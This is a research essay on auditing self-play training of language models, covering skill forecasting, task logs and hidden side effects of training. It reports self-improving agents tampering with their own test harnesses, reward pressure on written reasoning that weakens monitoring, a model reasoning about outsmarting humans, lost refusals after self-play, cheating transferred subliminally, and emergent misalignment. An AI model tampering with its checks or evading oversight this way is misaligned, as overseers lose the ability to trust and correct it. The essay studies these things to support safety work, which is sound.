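Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and companies to involve outside groups in assessing the risks. They don't say how capable a system would have to be, or what records an auditor should receive. A complete task log would be an obvious candidate, but companies would have reasons to resist sharing one, since it would expose their training priorities and its sections on hazardous tasks could themselves be dangerous.

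There is some evidence that a company's own checks aren't enough. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of models' written reasoning to the system that calculates rewards. Training can then teach a model to make its reasoning look good to that system, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before Anthropic noticed it.

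The system also must not be able to alter the log that describes it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined published records from four self-improving systems and one automated research system, and found changes in all five that undermined the software that runs and tests them. In the two systems that ran longest, some early changes were still present in the ancestry of the final agents dozens of versions later. Language models were good at detecting tampering in a test set the researchers built, but much less accurate at identifying its type.

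*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* proposes attaching a verifiable record of origin to every piece of training data. Software would look for unusual patterns in those records, and the developer would return to an earlier checkpoint if the software found any. The system would also score random samples a second time and hold back a batch if the two sets of scores differed too much. The paper doesn't test these protections, but most of them use ordinary techniques. A developer could also publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. This would reveal nothing about the tasks, but an auditor who later saw the log could tell whether anyone had altered it.

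Random checks of this kind would require examining few records when a fault is common. If an error affects 8% of training records, an auditor who examines 36 random records has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The error at Anthropic went unnoticed across several models, even though a few dozen records would probably have revealed it to someone who knew to check what the reward system had access to.

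## Whether a smooth total shows which skill will appear and when

People who expect self-play to stay predictable and those who expect surprises may both be right, because they are often forecasting different things. The curves that Levine and Bailey and colleagues fitted describe totals, such as an average error or the share of problems solved, but a safety team usually wants to forecast one skill, such as breaking into a server.

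### Ten skills and one average

Suppose a model learns ten skills in 100 rounds of training, one every ten rounds, and goes from complete failure to complete success at each skill in a single round. It learns one of these skills, breaking into a server, third in run A and ninth in run B.

| Round | Average score in both runs | Break-in success, run A | Break-in success, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
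| 40 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who fitted a line to the averages from the first 40 rounds would correctly forecast the average at round 80 in both runs. But the model can learn the ten skills in 3,628,800 different orders, all of which produce the same averages. If every order is equally likely, the best forecast for the break-in skill is round 55, with a standard deviation of about 29 rounds. When the average reaches 40%, the developer can infer only a 40% chance that the model can already break in.

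Adding skills to the test makes the average smoother without making any one skill easier to predict. Suppose each skill appears at an independent random time. When each has a 50% chance of having appeared, the average across ten skills has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points from run to run. With 1,000 skills, it is only 1.6 points. A very smooth curve may therefore reflect little more than the number of skills in the test.

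A developer who knew the order in which skills appear could use the curve to tell when each one would appear. How useful a smooth total is for safety therefore depends largely on how stable that order is.

### How smooth curves break down into steps

Developers can forecast totals fairly well over a limited range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how often a model with 12 billion weights would solve school and competition mathematics problems, using only models from the same family trained with less computing power. The forecasts for school problems were reliable once at least one of those models had used about a hundredth or more of the target model's computing power. People had selected the training text for all the models, and the forecasts were for average scores.

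Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked inside such a total. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its error on each token of a fixed set of test passages. A typical token's error stayed high for a while, fell quickly, and then stayed low. They described each token with the curve

ℓ(*t*) = ℓ_end + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(*t* − τ)))

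where ℓ(*t*) is the error at training step *t*, ℓ_end is the final error, Δ is the size of the fall, λ is its steepness, and τ is the learning time, when the fall is half complete.

These falls had nearly the same shape when the researchers lined them up by learning time. They differed mainly in timing, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later. The researchers then placed one standard fall at each learning time and added them up. The total closely matched the rate at which the overall error declined, so the smooth scaling law was a sum of many small steps. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data and the size of the model, in more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion weights.

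One of their results suggests some predictability. Each example token they show was learned at a similar time in three runs with different random seeds, so the text seems to have affected the timing more than the seed did. But predicting one word correctly is much simpler than having a skill, and the three runs used the same kind of data.

Changing the training data also changed the curve. Wang and colleagues estimated when each of a billion tokens is learned, then trained a model more heavily on passages with many tokens due to be learned next. Its error on test passages fell 11% faster. In another experiment, a sampling rule repeatedly gave more weight to the passages with the largest predicted improvement, and training was about 1.12 times as fast. That rule resembles a learnability reward, although it relied on curves fitted beforehand. A developer using the curve for the original data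 would have predicted that the model would reach each level of error later than it did. A proposer can change the data much more drastically, and can do so in every round.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disagreed about whether whole skills also arrive in steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, which are missing from smaller models and appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of computing power. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues observed that larger models improve predictably overall but can gain specific abilities that surprise even their designers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ganguli's group saw this as a problem for governance, especially if the surprises included deception.

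In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently, steady progress on single tokens looks like a leap on the test:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
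|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If the test gives credit for each correct token instead, the leap disappears.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Evidence from repeated training runs suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that scaling studies usually train one model of each size, but they trained 80 to 250 copies per setting, varying only the random seed.

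In one experiment, researchers took copies of a language model with half a billion weights, reset their last layers at random, and trained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not caused it. But the copies' overall training error showed no split, so nobody could have used it to tell which copies had learned the format.

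When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies failed to learn the format, but above 20% all of them learned it. So a skill can appear abruptly in a single model while the probability of learning it changes gradually, and a developer may be able to forecast only the probability. A self-chosen curriculum makes even that forecast harder, because nobody knows beforehand what share of the tasks will exercise a given skill.

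Jumps that come from how a task is scored can still be dangerous. If all ten steps of an attack must succeed, raising the success rate at each step from 70% to 90% raises the attack's chance of working from 3% to 35%. A developer could predict this by measuring the steps separately, but would first have to think of the attack.

### Whether skills arrive in the same order

Even skills that appear abruptly would be fairly easy to forecast if every model learned them in the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using saved checkpoints of nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion weights (ten models in the main comparison). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They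 counted a task as learned once a model got 80% of the examples right.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders, starting with copying, then changing letter case, then word forms and translation, and finally the harder and combined tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. It was still 0.87 for a pair trained on very different mixtures, one oriented towards code and the other towards ordinary language. This suggests that the order can survive a large change in the data, which is encouraging for forecasting self-play. The models learned combined tasks after their parts in 54 of the 76 cases checked.

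Even with a correlation of 0.81, a developer who uses one model's order to predict another's will misplace a typical task by about 15 places out of 91, compared with about 26 for someone who knew nothing about the order. The correlation may also somewhat overstate how similar the orders are, because tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place, which makes two models that fail the same hard tasks look more alike.

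The agreement also depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu, Sun and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a model can meet it while still being bad at the task. Safety thresholds resemble fixed pass marks, so the higher correlation under a fixed pass mark is probably more relevant.

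The same researchers reconstructed the learning curves of combined tasks without testing the model on those tasks during training. They compared the model's internal activity on each combined task with its activity on tasks whose learning curves they already knew. The reconstructions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method uses only examples that the model answers correctly, so it can't be used to anticipate a skill the model doesn't yet have.

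Chance plays a larger part in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the rest learned it at scattered points in training. All the models of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of a correct answer stayed very low until it jumped, so the score was little help in predicting the jump.

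The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint immediately gained most of the ability. A developer might therefore find some warning inside the model, although the researchers identified these patterns only after the skill had appeared.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on an artificial task with 16 separate rules, each determining one output from three of the 16 inputs. Models with different seeds learned the rules in different orders. The rules were about equally hard and none built on another, so little except chance could determine their order. The 91 language tasks, by contrast, vary widely in difficulty and often build on one another. The two results are consistent if difficulty and dependence determine the broad order of skills, while chance determines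 the order of skills that are about equally hard. The robot arm in *CURIOUS* also fits this explanation, since only the order of its last two skills varied.

However, all these language models learned from data chosen without regard to what they had already learned. In a self-chosen curriculum, what a model has learned affects what it trains on next. A learnability reward might keep the order in which skills appear stable by holding back hard tasks until the solver can sometimes complete them. It might also magnify early luck, as in the Pólya urn. The stable order that Liu, Sun and colleagues found doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

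### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of AI agents creating challenges for one another is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents played in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for using objects, but each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

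| Strategy | Training episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to shelters on top of boxes | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

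The researchers expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but two more followed. They had built the simulated world themselves, but hadn't foreseen that an agent standing on a box could grab it and move along with it. The waits between strategies were also irregular. Seekers took another 75 million episodes to start using ramps to get into the shelters, hiders needed only 10 million more to start locking the ramps, and the next strategy took a further 270 million. Someone who stopped watching at 300 million episodes could easily have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

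The reward was a poor measure of what the agents had learned. After the hiders discovered that they could lock every box, their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues had to watch the agents and count how often they moved and locked objects.

The sequence of stages depended heavily on scale and on variety in the environment. Each update normally used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of experience. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached the locked-ramp stage. Removing the walls cut the number of stages from six to four, and with only one agent on each team it fell to two. A developer who tested only a smaller or simpler version could have missed stages that appeared in the full one.

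There is much less evidence about random seeds. The paper plots three runs and describes one sequence of strategies for them. This is weak evidence that order is stable in general, because much of this sequence was unavoidable. For example, hiders have no reason to lock away the ramps until seekers start using them.

A variant of the game better shows what can change between runs. Seekers tried to collect food while hiders protected it, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. When the researchers varied a penalty for standing near the walls, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, but the training needed ranged from 35 billion to 140 billion samples of experience. The researchers failed to predict the strategy the first time. After one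 run they could have predicted it, but they would still have been badly wrong about when it would appear.

*AgentGarten* (October 2026) reported repeating the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment with an agent built on a pretrained model. One hider played one seeker. Each saw the world only through generated images, acted by writing short Python programs, and wrote down lessons after each round of five games. The hider built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seeker used a ramp by round 10 (within 50 games). The strategies appeared in the same order as in 2019, after a tiny fraction of the practice.

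*AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a comparison of learning efficiency, because the pretrained agent already knew what ramps and walls are. The agents also improved by writing notes rather than by training, and the paper describes only one recorded run. Still, the timings from 2019 would have been useless for forecasting the later agent. They would probably be just as useless for forecasting self-play that starts from a language model, because the model may need only a little practice to turn knowledge into a reliable skill. In another of the paper's simulated worlds, an agent driving a loader scored 30, 0 and 30 out of 100 in its first three rounds and 90.9 in the fourth.

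### Comparing many identical runs

The language-model results give some reason to expect skills to appear in a similar order each time. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), however, argues that small early changes can make an open-ended system diverge rapidly. Repeating a self-play run with many random seeds would test whether the order repeats, if researchers recorded when each skill appeared and which subjects the proposer chose. It appears that no published study has done this for language models that write their own tasks. *CURIOUS* comes closest, but it has only five runs and four predefined skills.

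Some systems already record part of what such a study would need. *Skill Self-Play* keeps a library of written skill packages that guide its proposer. In each of five rounds it added about 20 packages and retired obsolete ones, and by the end 86 had contributed usable training tasks. Repeating this with 20 seeds would show whether similar packages enter the library in the same rounds. Researchers would also have to test the solver, because the library can contain a package for a skill the solver lacks.

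The experiment needs a control group of models trained on tasks written by people, with the same amount of practice and similar difficulty. Without one, researchers couldn't tell whether differences between runs came from self-choice or from the random variation that affects all training. Another group could train on the recorded sequence of tasks from a single self-chosen run, so that these models would see model-written tasks but have no influence over them. If this group learned skills in a consistent order while the order varied across self-chosen runs, the feedback between solver and proposer would be the likely cause of the variation.

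Researchers would test every checkpoint on the same long list of skills, using fixed pass marks. They would then compare the order of arrival between runs and measure how widely each skill's arrival time varied. A handful of runs would not be enough:

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a skill that appears in one run in ten | Typical error in the estimated spread of arrival times |
|---|---|---|
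| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

The last column assumes that arrival times roughly follow a bell curve. The study should also include more than one model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that larger models acquire a given skill more consistently, as did Baherwani and colleagues, so differences between small models might exaggerate the problem for large ones, at least for skills that are easy for large models.

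If the self-chosen runs agreed as closely as the control runs did, a developer could learn the order in which skills appear from one pilot run. If the self-chosen runs varied more than the control runs while their average scores stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that self-choice makes skills harder to predict in a way that can't be seen in the total score. If both groups varied equally, the uncertainty would come from training in general, and who wrote the tasks would matter little for forecasting.

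Researchers could also apply Ecoffet and colleagues' splitting test at a series of checkpoints to find out when a skill became likely. Biologists have done something similar with *E. coli*. Richard Lenski's group grew twelve populations from a common ancestor, and after more than 30,000 generations one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that when they restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly from the later ones. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies this kind of replay to evolutionary computer programs. In self-play, if few copies restarted from round 40 learned to break into servers but most copies restarted from round 50 did, something in those ten rounds had made the skill likely, and researchers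 would know to read the tasks from those rounds.

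## Whether reading the tasks reveals what the model is learning

Reading the tasks from the rounds before a skill appears is useful only if the tasks show what the model is learning. Auditors who rely on them assume that a model mostly gets better at what it practises, but training can also improve a skill that few tasks seem to exercise, or change how readily a model uses the skills it already has.

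### Mathematics learned from code puzzles

The Absolute Zero Reasoner practised only on Python puzzles that it wrote itself, yet it improved more at mathematics than at coding. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions, each with 7 billion weights. The version built on a general-purpose model gained an average of 10.9 percentage points across six sets of mathematics problems and 3.2 points in coding. The version built on a coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding. An auditor who correctly labelled the tasks "programming" would still have misjudged where the model was improving most.

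Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with those of six models that other groups had trained on human-chosen coding tasks. Those models improved by an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because four of the six started from a version that had already been trained to follow instructions and was much better at mathematics to begin with.

| Starting model | Training tasks | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
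|---|---|---|---|
| General | Self-written Python puzzles | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| General | 8,500 mathematics problems | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Coding | Self-written Python puzzles | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Coding | 22,000 coding tasks (two models) | 23.9 | 27.5 and 28.5 |
| Instruction-trained | 2,000 to 22,000 coding tasks (four models) | 37.0 | 33.5 to 37.4 |

The coding model allows the fairest comparison. From the same starting point, self-play added 15.2 points and human-chosen coding tasks added about 4. The difference is large, but the groups that used human-chosen tasks also used their own training methods, so it may not come from who wrote the tasks. For the general model, there is no code-trained model to compare with. Both self-play models finished only one or two points above where the instruction-trained model started, so much of their gain may have come from habits that ordinary further training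 also teaches, such as working through a problem in steps.

The first two rows of the table matter more for an audit. The same starting model reached almost the same mathematics score whether it trained on code puzzles it wrote itself or on 8,500 mathematics problems, even though the two sets of tasks would have looked completely different to a reader.

Chance probably explains little of this. Three of the six tests have only 100 questions in total, so a few lucky answers can move the average, but the coding model also improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a test with 500 questions.

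Some of the puzzles involved mathematics, such as calculating the area of a triangle from its sides or finding neighbouring numbers that add up to a target. But the form of the puzzles also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only on puzzles that involve predicting a program's output, its gain in mathematics was 4.5 points instead of 10.9. An auditor should therefore record the kind of reasoning each task requires as well as its subject.

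The effect of training a model on puzzles it wrote itself varied greatly with the starting model. The same method added 7.7 points in mathematics to a coding model with 3 billion weights and 22.8 to one with 14 billion, but only 3.4 to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted these differences by reading the puzzles.

In its written reasoning, the Llama version also described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". They mention several such cases but give no rate and no comparison with the untrained model, so the cases are very weak evidence that self-play caused them. They are still a good reason to log the model's reasoning, because a log of only finished tasks and success rates would omit such passages.

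### Caution lost while practising harmless tasks

Self-play can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models on four benchmarks, before and after self-play. Three of the benchmarks measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and the fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures how often it refuses to write malicious software.

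| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

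All 14 figures fell. A drop of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be chance, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drops there. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and only one afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the two smaller models and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout the run. A developer who tested checkpoints regularly could have seen this trend, but probably only after several tests, because safety changed little between tests.

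They found a similar decline in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks that a curriculum generator writes. After training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 test cases, up from 39.5%. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, although each category had only about 14 cases. Before training, the agent refused a request to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied.

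These results concern refusal and caution, not which tasks a model can complete. The RedCode-Gen figures count any attempt at the malicious program as a failure to refuse, even if the code is useless, so they don't show that self-play made the models better at writing malware. SEAgent's figures reflect both caution and capability, because an agent that gets better at using software will finish more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. However, a separate measure of whether the agent intended to do something unsafe also got worse in most categories.

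Reading the tasks would have given no warning, because the self-written data contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and wears away easily. Self-play may add to this by strengthening a general tendency to comply, since a correct answer to a Python puzzle earns a reward and a refusal never does. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation in Absolute Zero.

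It would apply equally to puzzles written by people. Shao and colleagues distinguish misevolution, their name for such unintended changes, from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), where people control the data. But they had no comparison group that practised human-written coding tasks for as long, so their results can't show that self-choice caused the decline. Earlier studies also give good reason to think it didn't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites several in which fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even with a small amount of harmless data.

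The Absolute Zero models are also a weak test of how well refusals last, because they started from models that hadn't had the later training that usually teaches refusal. A released model might keep its refusals better. But SEAgent and a third system, with 70 billion weights, both started from models with more of this training, and the third system also became less safe.

A short round of safety training repaired some of the damage, raising the smaller general model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. The score was 64.0% before self-play, so the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400. But a developer would first have to notice the decline, which requires testing the model.

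### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Text written by a model can also carry information that no reader would see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student came to prefer owls too. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They found it when the two models came from the same starting model, but not when they came from different ones.

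The importance of the shared starting point follows from how training works. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. Let *J* describe how strongly each weight affects the model's output on the training text. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student learns by reducing the square of this difference, its first training step is

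step = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. How far the step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

δ · step = η‖*J*δ‖²

which can't be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. So the student moves towards the teacher, whatever the text is about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on that text at all.

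For example, suppose the models have two weights and the teacher's weights change by (1, 1). Both weights affect the choice of numbers equally, and the second also affects the model's favourite animal. The student's step is then proportional to (2, 2). This moves its second weight, so its favourite animal changes even though it was trained only on numbers. In a student with a different starting point, the second weight might do something unrelated.

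The most important question for a task audit is whether skills, as well as preferences, can pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed every example that mentioned counting letters or spelling and trained a student model on the remaining 11,000. The student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%.

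The results were weaker for a skill the student didn't already have. The researchers taught a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, which no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned the right answer format but did no better than always guessing the average. It learned part of the skill only when it was also given the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words. Tasks in a self-chosen curriculum usually reach the solver as plain text, so they are more likely to strengthen a skill the model already has than to give it a new one. But strengthening an unreliable skill can take a model past a capability threshold.

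Later studies differ on how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the prompts in training and testing differed. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small model when training all the weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

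Tang and colleagues also found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting point, but the effect is much smaller. Among the students that clearly picked up the preference, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher came from the same model, and 0.8 points when the two had different initial weights and were trained on their data in a different order. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting between two unrelated models.

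Researchers also disagree about where in the text the signal is, which matters for anyone trying to remove it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier experiments destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But when Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only how often each one appeared, small models of one family still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. Having an unrelated model rewrite every task might help, but these results suggest it wouldn't always work.

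### When proposer and solver are the same model

Subliminal learning in its original form is unlikely to matter much in Absolute Zero. In Cloud and colleagues' set-up, a trait passes from one model to another because the two differ. Absolute Zero uses a single model as both proposer and solver, so δ in the notation above is zero when the model writes a new task, and the model has no separate trait to pass to itself. The solver also learns from its own answers, which Python marks as right or wrong, rather than by imitating the proposer's text.

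It becomes more likely if the proposer and solver are separate models. Some systems train them as two copies of one starting model, and the proposer may develop traits of its own. If a developer then fine-tunes the solver on worked solutions the proposer has written, the two models are in much the same position as Cloud's teacher and student. The same is true if one generation of a model writes training text for the next.

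If the verifier is a model instead of a program, its scores can also pass on traits that the tasks don't show. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had small student models write invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge that had been instructed or trained to prefer one animal. The students never saw anything the judge had written. In 17 of 48 experiments, the student's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's favourite animal. The effect was tiny, and in several of the experiments the student's actual choices hardly changed. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourites, which is good evidence that the scores carried the trait.

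Kim and Choi explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

change in trait ∝ sum over answers of *A* × *k*

Here *A* is an answer's score relative to the other attempts at the same prompt, and *k* is how much more likely that answer would become if the model had slightly more of the trait. Suppose a model makes two attempts, and more of the trait would make the first more likely (*k* = 0.1) and the second less likely (*k* = −0.1). If a judge gives the first attempt +1 and the second −1, the sum of *A* × *k* is 0.2 and the trait grows. If the judge's scores are unrelated to *k*, the changes tend to cancel out.

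Replacing a judge model with a Python program closes the subliminal route, because a program has no preferences, such as a favourite animal, to pass on. But the formula also applies to judges without preferences. If the correct answers happen to be those that a bolder or more compliant model would give, even a perfectly accurate program will strengthen that trait. Reading the tasks would reveal neither the subliminal effect nor this one.

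### Narrow tasks with broad effects

Sometimes the training examples do contain something visibly wrong, but the effects spread surprisingly far. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

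Domingues and colleagues list many later examples of the effect, including models trained on incorrect advice and models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the other models' misbehaviour came from the bad answers rather than the subject matter.

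This is partly encouraging for a task audit, because an auditor could find the cause by checking the solver's answers for security flaws or cheating. But the auditor has to read those answers as well as the tasks, because the tasks may look ordinary.

Predicting the consequences is much harder. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. They also cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to produce models that sought control or violated privacy, while training on incorrect advice produced models that gave harmful recommendations. A reader could perhaps guess from the training data that incorrect advice would lead to harmful recommendations, but could hardly guess the effects of insecure code.

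In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how stable the effect is. They reproduced it with risky financial advice. At first, as few as 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, and training it on bad advice again didn't bring the misbehavior back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and this apparent resistance largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. The meaning of the text was therefore a poor guide to what training had done, which makes it even harder for an auditor to tell what a model is learning by reading its tasks.

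The model's state before training may be a better guide than the tasks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misbehaviour used a pattern of internal activity already present in the model. When the researchers blocked that pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. If the harmful persona is already in the model, the training data can activate it without describing it.

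### Which changes need a test of the model

A task audit is best at finding direct practice, such as a run of puzzles about breaking into servers. It can also find faulty verifiers and bad answers if the log includes them. Most of the other changes described here can only be found by testing the model:

| Change in the model | What the log shows | What a developer would need to test | Can human-written tasks cause it? |
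|---|---|---|---|
| Better at the practised skill | The practice itself | Success rate on similar new tasks | Yes |
| Better at another skill | Weak clues at most | Skills that the tasks don't cover | Yes |
| Less likely to refuse | Usually nothing | Harmful requests, at several checkpoints | Yes |
| Trait acquired from another model's text | Nothing readable | Preferences and behaviour on unrelated questions | Only if a model wrote some of the text |
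| Broad misbehaviour after narrow bad examples | The bad examples, but not their effects | Ordinary questions on other subjects | Yes |

The tests in the table can detect different problems. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a model that gave harmful answers to innocent questions showed little change on a standard set of harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

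All these tests also require someone to think of the right question. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. The method fine-tunes copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compares how the weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into everything it writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time, whereas the change from a useful skill should vary more between datasets. In the simplest case, the method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1, but dividing by the variance gives about 0.6 for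 the skill and 50 for the trait.

The researchers then amplified the model's change along the direction they had found, and the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other topics. A developer could try the same with batches of tasks from a self-play run, though nobody appears to have done so. Egan and colleagues warn that the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. It can also fail if a trait helps with the tasks, as eagerness to comply might in self-play.

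Human-written tasks can cause most of these changes too, so side effects that can't be seen by reading the tasks are a weak argument against self-chosen curricula in particular. But a developer can look for them earlier when the tasks are fixed and human-written, by training a trial model on exactly those tasks and testing it before the main run begins. A trial run of a self-chosen curriculum would produce different tasks from the main run. The developer can still train a fresh copy on the main run's recorded tasks afterwards to find out what a model learns from them, but the main model will already have learned it.

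## What self-chosen tasks do to capability evaluations

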